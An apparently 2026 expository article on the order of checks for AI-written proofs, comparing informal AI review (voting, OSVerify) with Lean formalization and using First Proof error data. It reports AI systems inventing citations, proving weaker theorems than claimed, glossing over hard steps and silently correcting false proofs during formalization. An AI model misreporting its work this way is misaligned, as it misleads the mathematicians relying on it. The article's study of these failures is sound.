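# Checking AI-written proofs before or after formalizing them: the order of checks and the cost of late errors

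## What lies between an AI-written proof and a computer-checked one?

A reader can check a mathematical proof by looking for steps that do not follow, or someone can rewrite it as code so that a computer can check every step. AI systems now take part in both. One model drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical language, the same model or another may read the draft for mistakes, and a later stage translates it into code. The order of these stages matters because translation takes substantial work, which may be wasted if the draft contains a false step. The translation may also succeed despite the false step, because the translating system found another route to the theorem, but the draft would still contain the error.

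An *informal proof* is written in ordinary mathematical language, as in a journal, and leaves out steps that a competent reader can fill in. A *formal proof* is code in which every inference must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, "all the way down to basic axioms and rules", as Lean's introductory textbook puts it. People or AI systems write formal proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that also checks them. Lean's users maintain *Mathlib*, its main community-reviewed library of formal mathematics, so that nobody has to reprove the basic facts about prime numbers or square roots.

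*Formalization* is the translation of an informal statement or proof into a formal one, and *autoformalization* is formalization by an AI. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, the AI is given a theorem already stated in Lean and an informal proof, and it succeeds if it produces a proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI must translate a whole text, including its definitions, theorems and arguments, without changing its meaning. They consider the second task much harder.

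### From the draft to the finished code

Formalization starts with the *formal statement*, which is the theorem written as code, without its proof. A theorem about square roots takes one line to state because Mathlib already defines real numbers, roots and irrationality. Research papers often introduce concepts that Mathlib lacks, and someone has to define these in code before stating the theorem. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, an autoformalization system that writes the missing definitions first. Theo then tests each definition by trying to prove a few well-known facts about it, much as a programmer tests a small function before building on it.

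A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same thing as the informal one. Suppose the theorem is that √2 + √3 is irrational, but the code states that √2 + √3 is not a whole number. That statement is true and easy to prove, but it is the wrong theorem. Real errors, such as an extra assumption, a missing condition, or two quantifiers in the wrong order, are less obvious.

The next stage is the *skeleton*, a formal development with the statements in place and the proofs missing. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and lets the surrounding code compile. According to Mathlib's *Control flow* page, Lean gives a warning wherever a proof uses it. The skeleton usually copies the shape of the informal proof, with one formal lemma for each lemma in the draft. For long developments, people also keep a *dependency graph*, a diagram that shows which results each proof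 relies on. Monticone, Welleck and Avigad, who work on tools for large Lean projects, describe its usual form, the blueprint, in which each node links a passage of ordinary mathematics to a piece of Lean code.

Then a person or a model fills in the proofs. LeanFlow, a system that Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026) present in a workshop poster, works through a queue of declarations one at a time. If the draft cites a theorem from an old paper that nobody has formalized, the project can instead declare the theorem as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Theo does this on purpose. When it formalized an OpenAI manuscript on point sets with many unit distances, it declared two results from earlier literature as axioms and proved the rest.

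Lean compiles the code as it is written and reports an error where a step fails, but the cause of the error can be hard to identify. *LeanTutor* (2026), a paper on a tutoring system for student proofs, points out that an error can mean that the mathematics is wrong, or that the mathematics is right but its translation into Lean is wrong. A third possibility is that the step is true and correctly translated, but the prover has not found a proof yet.

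The remaining job is to check that the code is faithful to the original text. Theo strips the comments out of the Lean code, so that they cannot influence the comparison, and has one model translate the bare code back into English. It then compares that English with the original theorem. It also compares the code with the text directly, and runs both comparisons on two different models. Many systems do this job early. LeanFlow has a model review its statements and locks them before any proving starts. The system in *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reviews the main theorem's formal statement before proof work begins and then keeps it fixed.

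### What the computer checks

When Lean accepts a finished proof, it has established that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one anybody intended. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether the theorem has a valid proof from "what does the theorem statement mean". The manual lists increasingly strict ways to validate a proof, even against someone trying to cheat. In the strictest, a person writes the theorem statement in a separate trusted file, and a tool confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. Even this method relies on the person having written the statement correctly.

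Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, break the goal of autoformalization into four properties:

- Lean accepts the code.
- The proof contains no `sorry` or similar placeholder.
- The formal statement says exactly what the informal theorem says.
- The formal proof follows the strategy of the informal one, including its intermediate lemmas.

Lean certifies the first two properties mechanically. The other two require comparing code with prose, which no program can settle in general, so a human or an AI has to judge them. The fourth is the easiest to forget, because Lean never checks the informal proof. A passed check establishes the theorem, but the AI's informal proof of it may still be wrong.

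In the usual editor, double blue check marks appear beside a theorem once Lean has accepted its proof, even if that proof relies on a lemma whose own proof is still `sorry`. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on. Three standard axioms always count as harmless. An entry named `sorryAx` means that the proof, or something it relies on, is unfinished. Any other name is an axiom that somebody declared, and the proof is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

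### Checking by reading

*Informal review* means that a person or a model checks an informal proof by reading it, without a proof assistant. In AI-written proofs, the reviewer often looks for a *hallucinated step*, which the AI presents as justified although it is false or unsupported. Phrases such as "by a standard argument" are a good place to look. A *fatal error* invalidates the proof, whereas a *repairable error* is one that the author can fix while keeping the main result, such as a wrong constant in an estimate that was stronger than the proof needed.

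Two numbers describe how good a reviewer is. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong proofs it rejects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct proofs it rejects. If a reviewer rejects seven of ten wrong proofs and two of ten correct ones, its catch rate is 70% and its false rejection rate is 20%. Both numbers are needed, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

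Research papers use other, conflicting names for these rates. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calls the catch rate the true negative rate (TNR) and the false rejection rate the false negative rate (FNR), so a "false negative" there is a good proof that the reviewer rejected. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a false negative is a bad proof that the reviewer accepted.

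### Three orders of work

Reading and formalizing can come in either order. *Review first* means that somebody reads the informal proof before anyone writes Lean, and sends it back or throws it out if it fails. *Formalize first* means writing Lean from a proof that nobody has reviewed. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives a simple reason to formalize first: if you are not sure a proof is correct, you can formalize it and see whether the argument breaks somewhere.

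Turing Agent formalizes first in this sense. It takes the informal proof as input and follows it, with no separate stage for checking whether the proof is right. Its design includes a good deal of "semantic review", but that review compares the Lean code with the source text.

The remaining option is to alternate between reading and compiling, and Theo is a fairly pure example. One agent writes an informal proof, and a critic reads it and returns questions, such as whether an inference needs an unstated hypothesis or whether a step proves something weaker than the text needs. The first agent revises until the questions stop or it hits a limit. Theo then splits the proof into lemmas and writes them in Lean with `sorry` in place of their proofs. A complicated lemma gets its own informal proof and its own round of criticism. If a formal attempt fails, the prover returns a diagnosis, such as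 a missing hypothesis or a lemma too weak for its job, and Theo goes back to whichever stage the diagnosis points to.

### A small example

Take the theorem that √2 + √3 is irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of two whole numbers. Suppose an AI offers this informal proof:

> *Lemma.* If x and y are positive irrational numbers, then x + y is irrational.
>
> *Proof of the theorem.* Both √2 and √3 are positive and irrational. By the lemma, their sum is irrational.

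The theorem is true, but the lemma is false. The numbers √2 and 2 − √2 (about 0.586) are both positive and irrational, but their sum is 2. The second is irrational because a whole number minus an irrational number is always irrational. The lemma is therefore a hallucinated step, and the error is fatal to the proof because the lemma was the entire argument.

People make a similar mistake. In the Lean forum thread *irrational*, vxctyxeha (2025) tried to prove that √2 + √7 is irrational by using a Mathlib theorem in the wrong direction. The theorem is that if a sum is irrational, then at least one of its two terms is irrational. Another user compared the attempt to √2 + (−√2), where the same reasoning would make zero irrational.

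Now send the AI's proof to Lean without reading it first. A skeleton might look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_irrational (x y : ℝ)
    (hx : Irrational x) (hy : Irrational y)
    (hx0 : 0 < x) (hy0 : 0 < y) : Irrational (x + y) := by
  sorry

theorem root_sum : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2 + Real.sqrt 3) := by
  have h2 : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := irrational_sqrt_two
  have h3 : Irrational (Real.sqrt 3) := by
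    exact_mod_cast Nat.prime_three.irrational_sqrt
  exact sum_irrational _ _ h2 h3 (by positivity) (by positivity)
```

The first block states the lemma, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The second proves the theorem by applying the lemma to √2 and √3, using Mathlib for their irrationality and showing that both are positive. The file compiles with a warning and no errors. The main theorem gets its double blue check marks, but `#print axioms root_sum` lists `sorryAx`. Turing Agent's test for a split into lemmas is whether Lean can derive the goal from them. This split passes even though the lemma is false, because the theorem does follow from it.

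One `sorry` remains, and it looks easy. A prover would naturally try a contradiction. Suppose that x + y is some rational number q. Then y = q − x, and a theorem on Mathlib's *Irrational real numbers* page shows that q − x is irrational. But that only gives back the assumption that y is irrational. Positivity adds that x lies between 0 and q, which doesn't help. Trying other theorems and searching for longer will also fail, because the lemma is false. Lean reports only an unfinished goal, as it would for a true lemma that is hard to prove.

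To get past the stall, somebody has to think of trying to prove the statement's negation. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test set for faithful translation of reasoning steps, uses the same principle and shows that a formal statement is false by finding a formal proof of its negation. Here the counterexample √2 and 2 − √2 proves the negation.

A strong formalizer may never get that far, because it can drop the lemma and prove the theorem by squaring. Underground Mathematics, a collection of school materials, gives the argument. Suppose that √2 + √3 equals a rational number r. Square both sides:

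r² = 2 + 2√6 + 3 = 5 + 2√6

Then √6 = (r² − 5)/2, which is rational. But √6 is irrational. If it were a/b for whole numbers a and b, then 6b² = a². The prime 2 divides a² an even number of times and 6b² an odd number of times, so they cannot be equal. So r cannot be rational.

Mathlib has what this proof needs, including a theorem that a number is irrational if some power of it is. The formalizer puts the new proof under the old formal statement and deletes `sum_irrational`, which is no longer used. The file compiles without warnings, and `#print axioms root_sum` now lists only the standard axioms. The formal statement is faithful. Three of the four properties from *AIProver* hold, but the fourth fails because the AI's written proof still relies on a false lemma. Anyone who reads that proof beside the finished code could easily think the code verifies it.

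The formalizer could also have kept the lemma and quietly added the hypothesis that (x + y)² is irrational. The lemma is then true, and the squaring argument moves into the main proof, where it proves the new hypothesis. *FaithformBench* calls this *silent correction*, where the informal step is invalid but its formal version is true. The finished file would then contain a lemma in the expected place that looks similar to the one in the draft.

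Bastounis and colleagues got ChatGPT to do much the same thing with a polynomial. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to turn this wrong proof into a Lean proof that compiles, it returned one with the correct factors.

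## How often are AI-written proofs wrong, and how badly?

AI systems claim to solve only some of the problems they attempt, and experts then reject some of those claims. The *yield* is the share of attempted problems that end in a correct proof, and the *error rate* is the share of offered proofs that are wrong. A system that offers no proof when it fails to solve a problem can have both a low yield and a low error rate. The error rate, not the yield, matters for the order of checks, because only offered proofs can be formalized.

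### Proofs that experts refereed

The most careful figures come from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its informal first round, in February 2026, the organizers released ten problems, gave the public a week to solve them, and did not grade the answers. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten and judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It had at first believed its proof of problem 2 as well, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises informal proofs. A majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions (Liu, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

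OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts, so its five out of ten is not the rate for a single unaided draft.

In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran four systems themselves, giving each one try at ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Two or three specialists then refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. Of the 39 solutions, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. The organizers count the first two grades as a pass, so 22 solutions (56%) failed.

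The third round, in October 2026, scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as correct. According to First Proof (2026), the negative scores were meant to make systems give no answer rather than a wrong one. The table combines the June verdicts with the October counts in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Most entries are *harnesses*, software that breaks a problem into steps and calls one or more models many times.

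| Round | System | Problems | Put forward | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil (academic harness) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot (academic harness) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI model) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| June | Momus (academic harness) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI model) | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| October | MerLean (academic harness) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
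| October | Siege (Anthropic harness) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize (harness on an open-weight model) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In October, different systems' error rates on the same ten problems ranged from 10% to 100%. The underlying model alone doesn't determine the error rate, since MerLean and ProofCouncil both used GPT-6 Astra and got different results. Siege solved only three problems, but it declined five, so only two of its five proofs were wrong, which is why yield and error rate need separate columns. Spending more also improves accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, while ProofCouncil's cost $1,888.

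### Larger collections, with less refereeing

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. According to Liu, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The claimed yield is therefore about 9% of the problems attempted, or 6% if only full solutions count. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

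The next day OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them, and with it a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. In total, it withdrew or revised 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, which is far below any error rate in the First Proof table.

The 2.4% figure is a lower bound because it includes only results in which somebody had found a problem within days, whereas First Proof's referees read every solution. About half of the results were unverified at release, according to Liu, and a review system has since found mistakes in eleven of the preprints. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

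Aletheia's study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, also from February 2026, had an even lower yield. The agent solved four open problems on its own, or 0.6% of the total. This figure doesn't measure how often Aletheia's proofs were wrong, because it excludes problems where the system gave no answer or a correct one that somebody had already published, as well as those it got wrong. Another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, ran into the issue of earlier publication. It proved several Erdős problems, and a second AI system formalized the proofs in Lean, but problem 397 turned out to have been a question in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, which neither informal review nor Lean would test for because they don't check whether a result is new.

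### What an error does to later work

Abouzaid and colleagues summarize the referees' reasons for each of the 39 verdicts, so readers can sort the errors by how they would affect a formalization built on the proof.

One fatal error was in an answer to problem 3, about a weighted sum of coin flips in which the weights add up to 1 and each coin lands heads with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which the sum is at least its average, p, with probability at least p. The UCLA system's proof relied on a comparison lemma, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to it. This is the same kind of error as the false lemma about irrational sums, but it is harder to spot here.

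Some fatal errors are easy to find. The first page of Momus's proof for problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, contains two inequalities that cannot hold at every size. If you double all the side lengths, one side of each inequality grows by a factor of 16 and the other by a factor of 32, so the inequality fails for large enough or small enough boxes. Other errors take a specialist to find. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for problem 5, on a random heat equation, cited a theorem as if it held at every starting point. The theorem holds only at *almost* every point, which allows exceptions on a negligible set, and ruling out those exceptions was the whole difficulty of the problem.

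Other errors were repairable. When referees were unsure whether a gap was minor, the organizers told them to count it as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the area to fix it and would not need to check the fix. A proof that needed major revision could still be salvageable with more work. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's proof on problem 10.

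The fourteen revisions in OpenAI's October release included repaired proofs, clearer hypotheses, an update to one outdated citation and some corrected statements. A corrected statement causes more trouble for a formalizer than a repaired proof, because anyone who had already formalized the old statement has the wrong theorem in their code.

Misused citations don't always make a proof wrong. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had posed the problem, without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. A journal would probably reject the proof immediately for that, but the mathematics was right, so the missing citation wouldn't affect a formalization. A proof does have a gap when it relies on a result that the cited source doesn't contain. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem essentially equivalent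 to the problem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had posed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. For problem 3, the same model cited the literature for a lemma that would have implied a form of an open conjecture.

An invented theorem can go unnoticed in a project that declares cited results as axioms. If the theorem attributed to Guth were declared as an axiom, the deduction would compile, and only a person or model that opened Guth's paper would discover that the theorem was invented.

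Finally, a proof can be correct but prove the wrong statement. On problem 4, the UCLA system proved a different and weaker theorem, which follows from standard facts. A formalizer who took the statement from the draft could write flawless Lean code for it. Momus made a related mistake on problem 10 by inventing a wrong definition of the property it was supposed to establish. A checker can catch errors like these by comparing the draft's statement and definitions with the original problem, without following the proof.

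### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

Suppose 40 of 100 draft proofs are wrong, and someone formalizes all 100 without reading them first. If 36 of the 40 errors are repairable, the formalizer gets stuck at each bad step, someone fixes it, and most of the code stays. Only the four formalizations with fatal errors are lost. If 36 of the errors are fatal, 36 formalizations are lost, or at least everything written before the error was found. The error rate is 40% in both cases, but nine times as many formalizations are lost in the second, so the case for reading first is much stronger there.

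The June results were closer to the second case. The editors gave 19 of the 22 failed proofs a grade of "reject," which was meant for proofs whose strategy was not clearly salvageable. OpenAI's October release had the opposite mix, with 14 revisions and three withdrawals. The results differ partly because OpenAI chose what to publish, while the June referees graded whatever the systems returned, including at least four rejected solutions that were openly labeled as partial. An openly partial proof is also a fairly harmless failure, because the formalizer knows from the start that it is incomplete.

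The June referees complained repeatedly that the AI systems worked out the routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by citing "standard arguments". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for problem 8 covered easy material at length but gave the crucial claim one vague paragraph, with citations to important works that were irrelevant to it. A formalizer who starts at the top of such a proof could finish many true lemmas before reaching the step that fails.

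A reader can't always tell whether an error is fatal or repairable. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 8 relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a lot of time considering how to prove it, and debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it, but the error will turn out to have been repairable if someone later proves the claim.

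### Why published rates mislead

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites audits which found that many AI evaluations leave out runs that failed, crashed or were skipped, and that a different reporting rule can change the scores materially. In the June round, for example, ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept giving errors, so its result is six out of nine or six out of ten, depending on whether the crash counts as a failure.

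Published manuscripts may also differ from what the model first wrote. In August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model formalized them only afterwards. Any mistakes fixed along the way are missing from the public record, but a pipeline working from raw drafts would encounter mistakes of this kind.

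The error rates also depend on which problems were chosen. Before the June round, the organizers tried the candidate problems on several public models. None solved any of the ten problems in the final set, and the organizers dropped one candidate because a model had immediately reduced it to a known result. They also required each problem to have a human proof of at most eight pages, a limit they raised to twelve for October. Within the set, the AI systems did best where the literature already contained something similar. Three of the four systems solved problem 2, all by adapting Schwartz's earlier proof. Errors are probably less common than these tables show in proofs of routine lemmas, and more common in attempts at famous open problems.

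Test sets for proof reviewers can also be mistaken for representative samples of AI-written proofs, but their error rates depend on which proofs were included. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) starts from the same 39 June solutions, discards all those from one error-prone system, and ends up with 16 proofs, of which 13 (81%) are flawed, compared with 56% in the full June round. The set in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* has 59 invalid solutions (63%) and 35 valid ones.

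Graders also disagree with each other and change their minds. One June referee placed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for problem 10 "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection", while another recommended major revisions because the rest of the strategy seemed coherent. OpenAI reversed its opinion of its February proof within a week of posting it. On a ten-problem test, one such reversal changes the error rate by ten percentage points.

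## How many errors does informal review catch before formal work begins?

An AI reviewer built on a fairly weak model can catch about 60% of wrong research-level proofs while rejecting no more than 5% of correct ones. Reviewers built on stronger models have found errors in manuscripts that had already passed as many as twelve AI checks, but those cases don't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

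AI review was much worse in 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested language models on 83 published scientific papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. When the models reviewed the same papers eight times, they rarely found the same errors again.

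### Single judges and voting

The simplest kind of AI review, which researchers call *LLM-as-a-judge*, is to give a model the problem and the proof and ask whether the proof is correct. A single judge returns only "pass" or "reject", so there is no threshold to adjust if it rejects too many correct proofs.

In voting, the same model judges the proof several times, say 16, and the system rejects the proof if the number of rejections reaches a threshold. With a higher threshold, the system rejects fewer correct proofs but accepts more wrong ones.

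Adding more votes soon stops improving the catch rate. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, going from 16 votes to 64 left the catch rate on research-level proofs at 35.6%, with false rejections capped at 5%. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to reject a given proof, but they don't make the model better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones. Suppose a model rejects a certain wrong proof 30% of the time, because it usually overlooks the error, and a certain correct proof 40% of the time, because it tends to misread an unusual step. No threshold will reject the wrong proof and keep the correct one, however many votes the system collects.

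### A referee with a fresh context

A model's *context* is the text it works from when it answers. When a model checks a proof it has just written, its context still contains the reasoning behind the proof, including any mistaken reason for believing a false step. Liu compares such a model to an author, who tends to believe their own proof, and says that self-checking reduces errors only mildly.

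Rethlas, an open-source proof-writing agent that Liu helped develop, therefore separates the author from the referee. The author keeps its context from one draft to the next, so it has a record of which ideas failed. Each draft goes to a new referee, which receives only the draft and its references. Like Theo's critic, the referee sends its objections back to the author, as a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and hints for repairs. It accepts the draft only if both lists are empty.

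On one problem about matroids, combinatorial structures that generalize linear independence, Rethlas wrote drafts in three runs and the referee accepted none of them. On another problem, about algebraic groups, Rethlas produced a correct argument with a bad citation. The agent has to quote every outside theorem in full, and the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, so it cited a survey article instead. The survey's version left out the part the proof used. The referee's instructions include checking references, but the finished proof still contained this citation. If a formalizer had declared the survey's theorem as an axiom, the next step of the proof would not have followed from it.

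Giving the referee a fresh context removes the influence of the author's reasoning, but a referee that runs on the same model as the author shares its weaknesses and may overlook the same errors.

### Proposing errors and testing them

OSVerify, which a Stanford team introduced in October 2026, divides the review itself between two agents. One agent, the *proposer*, looks for anything that might be wrong. The other, the *validator*, examines one suspected error at a time. A review has five steps:

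1. The proposer reads the whole proof and lists possible errors, quoting the passage it objects to and explaining why the error might sink the proof.
2. It splits the proof into two parts, and each part into two again, unless a part is already too simple to split. It then looks for errors in each part, with the full proof still in its context. In the standard setup this gives up to seven passes.
3. The system merges identical objections.
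4. The validator receives the problem, the full proof and one objection. It labels the objection as not real, minor or substantial, where "substantial" means that the error invalidates the proof. It does this 16 times for each objection.
5. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any single objection received. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system rejects the proof.

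The design relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find, and one of the test proofs shows why this is plausible. The proof concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, and claims that every cut must run all the way across. For a counterexample, cut a square in half horizontally, then cut only the bottom half vertically. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, at a point that is a corner of the two bottom pieces but not of the top one. Anyone can check this counterexample in a minute, but finding it is harder, and expert annotators had marked the proof as correct. The OSVerify team re-examined the 42 solutions in that test set that the experts had passed and found that five were wrong.

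The team also measured how well one model separated wrong proofs from correct ones, and substantial objections from the rest. They used AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random pair, one item from each group, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on objections. However, the labels for the objections came from another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, so the second score partly measures agreement between two models.

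OSVerify is designed to maximize the catch rate while keeping the false rejection rate below a fixed cap. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* calls this *one-sided verification*. The cap is needed because correct proofs of hard open problems are rare, and rejecting one could mean losing a discovery.

### Results on three test sets

The team used three sets of proofs. Putnam100 has 58 wrong and 50 correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Hard2Verify has 163 wrong and 37 correct AI-written solutions to competition problems. FirstProof-Eval has 59 wrong and 35 correct solutions to the twenty problems from the first two rounds of First Proof, and humans wrote 17 of the 94.

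The reviewers ran on gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, two models from 2025. The team chose weak models because the latest ones might solve the problems themselves, which a reviewer of new research usually can't do. The reviewers also had no access to reference solutions or Lean.

The table gives the catch rates for gpt-oss-120b when it may reject at most 5% of correct proofs.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
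|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Voting (16 votes) | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that the single judge rejected more than 5% of correct proofs, so it could stay under the cap only by passing everything. For the last row, the team trained the validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors, none of them from First Proof. With gpt-5-mini, the catch rate on FirstProof-Eval was 42.6% for voting and 60.0% for OSVerify.

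These percentages are based on small numbers. On FirstProof-Eval, voting caught about 21 of the 59 wrong proofs, OSVerify about 34, and the trained version about 37. OSVerify's gain of about 13 proofs over voting is substantial, but training added only about three more. The set has only 35 correct proofs, so under the 5 percent cap a reviewer could reject one of them but not two.

The catch rates for voting and OSVerify are also somewhat too high, because the team chose the thresholds using the same proofs on which it measured those rates. Someone using OSVerify on new drafts would have to set the threshold in advance. The team tried this on the Putnam problems, using 100 other correct solutions to set a threshold that aimed for at most 5% false rejections. OSVerify then caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and rejected 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting caught none, because its threshold was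 so high that even 16 rejections out of 16 didn't reach it.

The untrained validator performs poorly under a stricter cap. If OSVerify may not reject any correct solution, its catch rate on Putnam100 with gpt-oss-120b falls from 70.4% to zero, because at least one correct solution scored as high as any of the wrong ones. With the trained validator, the catch rate under the same cap is 85.8%.

### How many drafts reach the formalizer

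For someone planning to formalize AI-written proofs, the practical question is how many drafts they will have to work on for each correct one. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct. The number of drafts that pass review for each correct draft that survives it is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

where TNR is the catch rate and FNR is the false rejection rate. The 1 is the correct draft itself, and the fraction is the number of wrong drafts that come with it.

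If 100 of 1,000 drafts are correct (p = 0.1), then without review the formalizer receives all 1,000, or 10 for each correct one. Voting at the FirstProof-Eval rates keeps 95 correct drafts and lets through 577 of the 900 wrong ones, leaving about 7.1 drafts to formalize for each correct one. OSVerify also keeps 95 correct drafts but lets through only 378 wrong ones, which lowers the ratio to about 5.0. Review with OSVerify halves the number of formalizations per correct proof, but four out of five drafts that reach the formalizer are still wrong.

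The benefit shrinks as the drafts improve. The table shows the results of applying the same catch rates to the whole of First Proof's June round and to ProofCouncil's October result.

| Share of correct drafts | No review | Voting | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 44% (June round) | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 90% (ProofCouncil, October) | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

In the last row, out of every hundred drafts, OSVerify would stop about six wrong ones and reject four or five correct ones. That isn't worthwhile if rejected drafts are thrown away, but it may be if they go back to their authors with the objection attached. The calculation assumes that OSVerify's catch rate stays the same as the authors improve, which is doubtful because the errors in a strong system's proofs are probably harder to find.

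Review also takes some computing. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per solution, about half of them for checking whether the errors it proposed were real. Liu estimates that reviewing a research paper takes one to five hours to run and uses less than a tenth of a weekly subscription quota.

### Reviews of new research

Outside the test sets, the OSVerify team used the system with stronger models to review eleven OpenAI preprints of new mathematics, including papers on Kakeya sets in four dimensions and on unit distances in the plane. OSVerify found at least one nontrivial mistake in each paper, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. OpenAI's own models had missed them. After revisions, the main conclusions of all eleven papers still held.

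These errors were therefore repairable. A pipeline that discarded every paper with a confirmed mistake would have lost eleven papers whose main results were right. The review would still have helped a formalizer, because some of the corrections may affect the statements to be formalized, and correcting a sentence takes less work than correcting the code built on it.

The draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture passed several informal reviews. The Manin constant is a number attached to certain elliptic curves, and the conjecture, open for over fifty years, is that it always equals 1 or −1. In *On The Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) describe how they obtained the proof with AI. AI agents first claimed to have solved the problem, but the human authors noticed that the agents had proved only a weaker statement. After more prompting, the agents produced a full proof. Chi then ran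 twelve separate checks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake.

Liu next ran OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. It found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system that extends the rational numbers. The claim affected three places in the paper, and OSVerify suggested a fix. Another run, this time with GPT-6 Astra, found nothing further.

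The twelve clean checks were much weaker evidence than they seemed. If each check had had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 tries. More likely, the error was of a kind that these models usually overlook when asked to check a whole paper, so a thirteenth check of the same kind would probably have missed it too.

Liu also describes how Q. Tang used AI to write a proof of Kamnitzer's 2022 conjecture that two bases with different constructions are the same. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error that invalidated it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof. Anyone who trusted the ordinary reviews would have started formalizing an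 invalid proof both times.

All these cases come from people close to OSVerify. Liu is one of its developers, a coauthor of the Manin paper and the source for the Kamnitzer case. The cases are good evidence that OSVerify can find errors that ordinary AI review misses. But people tend to write up reviews that find something, so the cases can't be used to estimate what share of errors OSVerify catches. They also don't include a count of false alarms.

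### Reviewing a paper before writing Lean

*PaperFormalizer* (October 2026) describes a system that reviews a paper in ordinary language and then formalizes it, so its results show what each stage found. The system is meant for researchers who want to check their own papers.

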